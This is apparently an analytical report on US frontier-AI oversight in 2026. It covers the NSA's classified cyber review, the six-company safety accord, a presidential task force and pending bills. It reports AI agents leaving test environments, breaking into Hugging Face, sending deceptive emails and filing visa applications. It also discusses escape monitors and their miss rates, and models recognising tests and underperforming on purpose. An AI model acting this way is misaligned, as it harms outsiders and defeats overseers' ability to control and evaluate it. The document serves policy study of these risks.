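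Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre was never fully independent, since the president can also dismiss the commerce secretary. But one of its new managers reportedly told it to stop publishing. If he withheld a finding for political reasons, outsiders would have no history of regular reports to compare against.

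### The request about British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

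The request is consistent with the order, which gives the government access ahead of "other trusted partners". But it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as one.

How much the wait harms safety depends on the release date. With Larch, British testers who had to wait until 1 March would still have a month before the public release. If the company skipped the partner stage and released Larch to everyone on 1 March, the testers would have no time before release. The British institute had tested models jointly with the American one since 2024, and a second team can find faults the first missed.

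The administration soon reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The federation objects that no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. If a fault in the NSA's test software made Larch's attacks fail, so that Larch scored 40 instead of 70, the NSA would declare it not covered. The company would have no reason to doubt the result because it can't see the test.

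The NSA has a good claim to the job. It knows which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting, much of that knowledge is secret, and few other organizations could judge whether an attack written by a model would work on a well-defended network. The order also requires the director to consult the White House and other agencies, but this is a weak check unless they can rerun the tests.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would probably catch errors like the one with Larch, but it would do less about political pressure, because the assessors would depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the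 NSA. The extra assessment would also have to fit within a review of at most 30 days.

### Secret criteria

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports their argument that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models. Opponents of regulation also criticized the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "de facto licensing" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

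There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail published tasks while remaining good at hacking. Publishing detailed tests could also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers possible. Some of the critics accept this, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

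*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key length that triggered a restriction but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish which kinds of ability lead to a review, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in common software without human help. The developer of Larch could then predict the outcome fairly well while the 100 test systems stayed secret.

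De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would let Congress check whether reviews finish within the stated "up to 30 days", without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

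### Skill at hacking and the inclination to hack

The classified benchmarks, like the joint tests of 2024, measure a model's ability to do a task it is given. They don't measure how likely it is to take actions nobody requested. Ability and behavior can differ greatly, as a comparison of two imaginary agents shows.

| Agent | Tries to break into a system unasked | Succeeds when it tries | Break-ins per million tasks |
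|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but well behaved | Once in 500,000 tasks | 70% | 1.4 |
| Unskilled but badly behaved | Once in 2,000 tasks | 4% | 20 |

A threshold based on skill would cover only the first agent, although the second breaks into 14 times as many systems.

The usual reply is that an agent's capability limits the damage it can do. An unskilled agent gets into a few badly protected websites, while a skilled one might get into a power company. If each of the skilled agent's break-ins does 100 times as much damage, the skilled agent does seven times as much harm in total. An agency with limited staff would be right to start with skilled agents, especially if it mainly worries about a catastrophe.

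But this reply applies only to harm that requires skill. An agent with permission to edit a hospital's patient database can delete the records without hacking anything. The reply also doesn't help with models above the threshold, because officials know that an unintended act by one of these could be serious but not how likely it is.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In one of several agent incidents that summer, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had left the test environment. A score for hacking skill would not have included these actions, which the institute found by examining what the models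 had done.

Officials could use the 30 days of access to do the same. The reported preference for nearly finished models would help, since testers need the version that customers will use. The 30-day limit would make rare behavior hard to measure. To be 95% confident that Larch attempts an unrequested break-in less than once in 500,000 tasks, testers would need 1.5 million runs without an attempt by the 3/n rule, or 50,000 a day. They could automate that many simple tasks, but probably not long ones, and the result would mean little if Larch could detect that it was being tested. A smaller set of tasks designed to elicit break-in attempts would be more practical.

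Testing Larch alone would also miss problems that arise when several agents work together. De Mooy points out that agents can share information and tools, and that one agent's failure can spread to others. She recommends reviewing the whole system, including the data and tools each agent can access, whereas the unit of review under the order is a single model.

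## September to December 2026: agent incidents, the company accord and bills in Congress

The June order selects models by how well they hack when testers tell them to, but during 2026 several AI agents got into other organisations' systems without instructions to do so. The incidents led to an accord between six companies and the White House, while Congress debated whether to make safety reviews compulsory.

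### When agents left their tests

In the best-known case, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists more cases. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from an evaluation and accessed other people's systems without authorisation. A State Department spokesman said in October that an Anthropic model under test had also submitted visa applications.

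On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use or release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could carry out another 17 in that time. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that the 2016 White House report had called on AI developers to borrow from older engineering fields.

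As far as is publicly known, neither the developers nor any outside attacker had directed the models at the systems they entered. These cases are therefore unintended behaviour rather than misuse, which requires a person with a harmful aim. The distinction is less clear in a test of hacking skill, because the testers do tell the model to break into a system, though not the one it ends up entering. Safeguards against misuse help little here, since they mostly teach a model to refuse criminals, and the testers are legitimate users.

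People made mistakes too, since a model can't reach a stranger's server unless somebody has left a route to it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Better isolation might have prevented the harm even if nobody learned why the model acted as it did. But customers will deliberately give the same model internet access, and isolating it during tests won't protect outsiders then.

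Most federal advice on frontier models concentrates on the weeks before release, which fits poorly with the timing of these incidents. The models caused damage while developers were still testing them, a mild version of the problem Andrew Critch raised with the White House in 2016.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, the day Trump renamed AI, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document, including a page of signatures. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. It is known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of July 2023, did not sign it.

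As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers meant it to have. They run during both training and deployment, and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among other risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
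3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Under a clause in the first layer, written with the year's incidents in mind, companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Duball's article prints the last words as "intended ways", almost certainly by mistake, since that would forbid models to use systems as their owners intended.

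The clause covers more than the June order's classified benchmarks. A model that files a visa application has used a government system in a way its developer presumably did not intend, but a test of hacking skill would not detect this because no hacking is involved. The clause does not specify whose intentions count. If a customer tells an agent to collect prices from a website that bans agents, the customer intends the access but the website's owner does not. A company could reasonably read the clause either way, so an auditor would need to know which reading to apply.

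Suppose a company runs its agents in a sealed test network, with a monitor meant to raise an alarm whenever an agent contacts an outside computer. The internal team stages 50 fake escapes and the monitor detects 46. The true detection rate could be from about 81% to 98%, but the team is satisfied. An outside evaluator then stages another 50, designed without looking at the team's, and the monitor detects only 31. The monitor's builders had probably tuned it to the escapes they could imagine. The board committee sees both results and tells the managers to fix the monitor.

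That works only because the evaluator could run its own tests. The company's logs would have shown every alarm the monitor raised but none of the escapes it missed. If each of the three upper layers misses a serious fault one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). But if they all depend on the same incomplete logs, they can all miss it every time. The evaluator's access therefore matters more than the number of layers, and Mascellino mentions no terms on access.

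### Compared with the promises of 2023

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| When the checks happen | Before release | During training and deployment |
| Unintended behaviour | Self-replication and the effects of tool use | Alignment, and access to systems in unintended ways |
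| Unintended effects | Bias and discrimination | Not among the reported risks |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Role of outsiders | Help to red-team the model | Judge whether the company's controls work |
| Who sees the results | The public, in company reports | The board committee |
| If testers find a fault | No stated effect on release | The company should fix it; no stated effect on release |
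| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |

The accord is better on unintended behaviour and covers the period in which the incidents happened. It also requires companies to fix faults, which fills part of a gap in the 2023 text.

The changed role of outsiders is harder to judge. In 2023 the companies promised that outside experts would attack the model itself, but an auditor of controls may never test it. A developer whose model often tries to leave its test environment could pass the audit because its monitoring catches most of the attempts. That might be acceptable inside the company's own network, but a customer who buys the model gets the same behavior without the developer's monitoring.

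Dropping public reporting is a clearer step back. Outsiders could at least read what a company chose to report under the 2023 commitments, but under the accord the findings go to directors, who have a legal duty to shareholders and no obvious reason to publish bad news.

Each company also hires its own assessor, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already pursue companies that deceive customers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it never had would risk FTC action. But the FTC would first have to show that the company had broken its promise, which is easy if no auditor exists but very difficult if the dispute is over whether a control "works".

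### Whether the companies can police themselves

The chief executives argued that safety and progress go together. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that developers were "moving together as one". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has pressed hardest for slowing frontier development, was more guarded, speaking of "very real risks" and saying that how to address them was still under discussion.

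Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation let the companies begin at once, and they can change a control within days when an agent finds a way around it, while a regulator normally has to make a new rule. The accord leaves room for Congress to write the measures into law later, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

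Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". A company may want to spend two months fixing a model that sometimes leaves its test network, but it could lose customers if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, and the accord does not require the rival to wait.

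Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent agent incidents even without a regulator. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into another company and doing $5 million of damage, the expected damage is $100,000. A developer that would have to pay for the damage has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing it. Without liability, the developer's only incentive is to protect its reputation. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain when agents cause harm, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

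A court in San Francisco may decide whether a developer can use its model's autonomy as a defence. In a class action over the Hugging Face breach, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that autonomy is no defence. If the court agrees, developers will find it harder to excuse harm that they did not tell a model to cause, and will have more reason to test for what models do unprompted. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm.

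Audit firms have objected to the accord's third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules on assessors so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both authors have something to gain. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses, and a rule that only accredited firms may do the audits would bring it customers.

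They are probably right anyway. If one audit firm in four would approve a company's poor controls, and the firms judge independently, a company that quietly approaches five firms has a 76% chance of finding at least one that will approve. A firm known for strictness would lose this business, so careful auditors would be the first to face pressure to relax their standards. Accreditation would help with incompetence, but less with the conflict of interest, because the company would still choose and pay its assessor. Having a public body assign the assessors would address the conflict more directly.

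### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government is responsible for.

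After the visa applications came to light, and before its first official meeting, it took its first action, telling AI companies to report any "rogue behavior" by their products and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

Incident reports could be very useful, because after one company has an accident, every other company can test its own systems for the same problem. But officials would have to define which incidents count, as the car regulator did for crashes, and that is difficult for agents. If every unintended action counted, officials would get too many reports to handle, since a single agent might open the wrong file a thousand times a day. Counting only successful break-ins would leave out failed attempts, which are the best warning that a later one might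 succeed.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started the 120 days, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
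- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

The first two areas are mostly about attackers and have been on federal lists since 2023. The third could cover agents that act against their operators' wishes. Listing it with the other two is a change from 2025, when the commerce secretary's instructions to the testing centre gave only forms of misuse as examples of risk.

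On 3 December, officials from the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord, which until then had none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates given in a White House statement.

| Due by | Steps for each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for technical controls |
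| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The order of these dates is odd because the auditor has to be in place a month before the company has standards to audit against. That month might be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but the auditor would later be judging rules it helped to write. The board committee may also be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished the same week, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting.

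Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company that signs a contract on 30 December and receives its first report in 2028 would have met the deadline. The pledges also remain voluntary. But in January anyone will be able to check whether six named companies have hired an auditor and announced a roadmap, which is more than they could check under the September text.

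### Congress before January 2027

In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published the *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*, with 89 recommendations. The report favoured an incremental approach, because the technology was changing quickly, and regulation by sector, with existing agencies overseeing AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would continue to judge medical AI and could keep an unsafe device off the market. No agency has that role for general-purpose models, so nobody would gain the power to block their release.

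After the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the report's principles and proposed laws, and that consensus was "elusive". He has a point about the technology, since agents that break into other companies' systems were not a practical problem in 2024. But if the plan is outdated, that is a reason to write a new one. His argument is stronger against writing technical thresholds into a statute, and Congress could avoid doing so by letting an agency set and update them.

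On 29 September, the day of the companies' accord on voluntary safety reviews, opponents blocked a bill in Congress that would have made such reviews mandatory.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was before the House by July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. A draft bill released by a bipartisan pair of House members would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

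On that description, developers would do the testing themselves, and disclosure would be the main check on them. Catastrophic risks could include misuse and loss of control over an agent, but probably not the visa applications or a model that gives worse service to people who write in Vietnamese. The limit on state laws could also remove some existing protection. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what developers would have to disclose and whether a federal agency could act on the disclosures.

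Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. "Superintelligent" has its usual meaning here, not the one in Trump's renaming order. Reason objects that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

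A ban would still require tests, because someone, presumably the new department, would have to establish whether a system has a forbidden trait. The developer would badly want the answer to be no. If the model could recognise the test and perform worse on purpose, the department might clear a system it was supposed to stop. Even so, the bill has the strongest power over release of any of these proposals, because a system that meets the definition would be illegal whether or not it was sold.

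Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, published its own proposal, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), in December. The proposal cites "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with rigorous tests by developers and independent assessors. It also raises the possibility of banning the most dangerous capabilities by law. The burden would fall mainly on companies at the frontier, so Microsoft gives up less by supporting these measures if its own models are a step behind. Government testers would need far more money. The federal testing centre's budget is $10 million a year, about 7% of the estimated cost, given earlier, of one large training run in 2023.

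None of the bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, was a priority for the next Congress, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause in a Senate speech in early December. Democrats will control both houses from January. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house.
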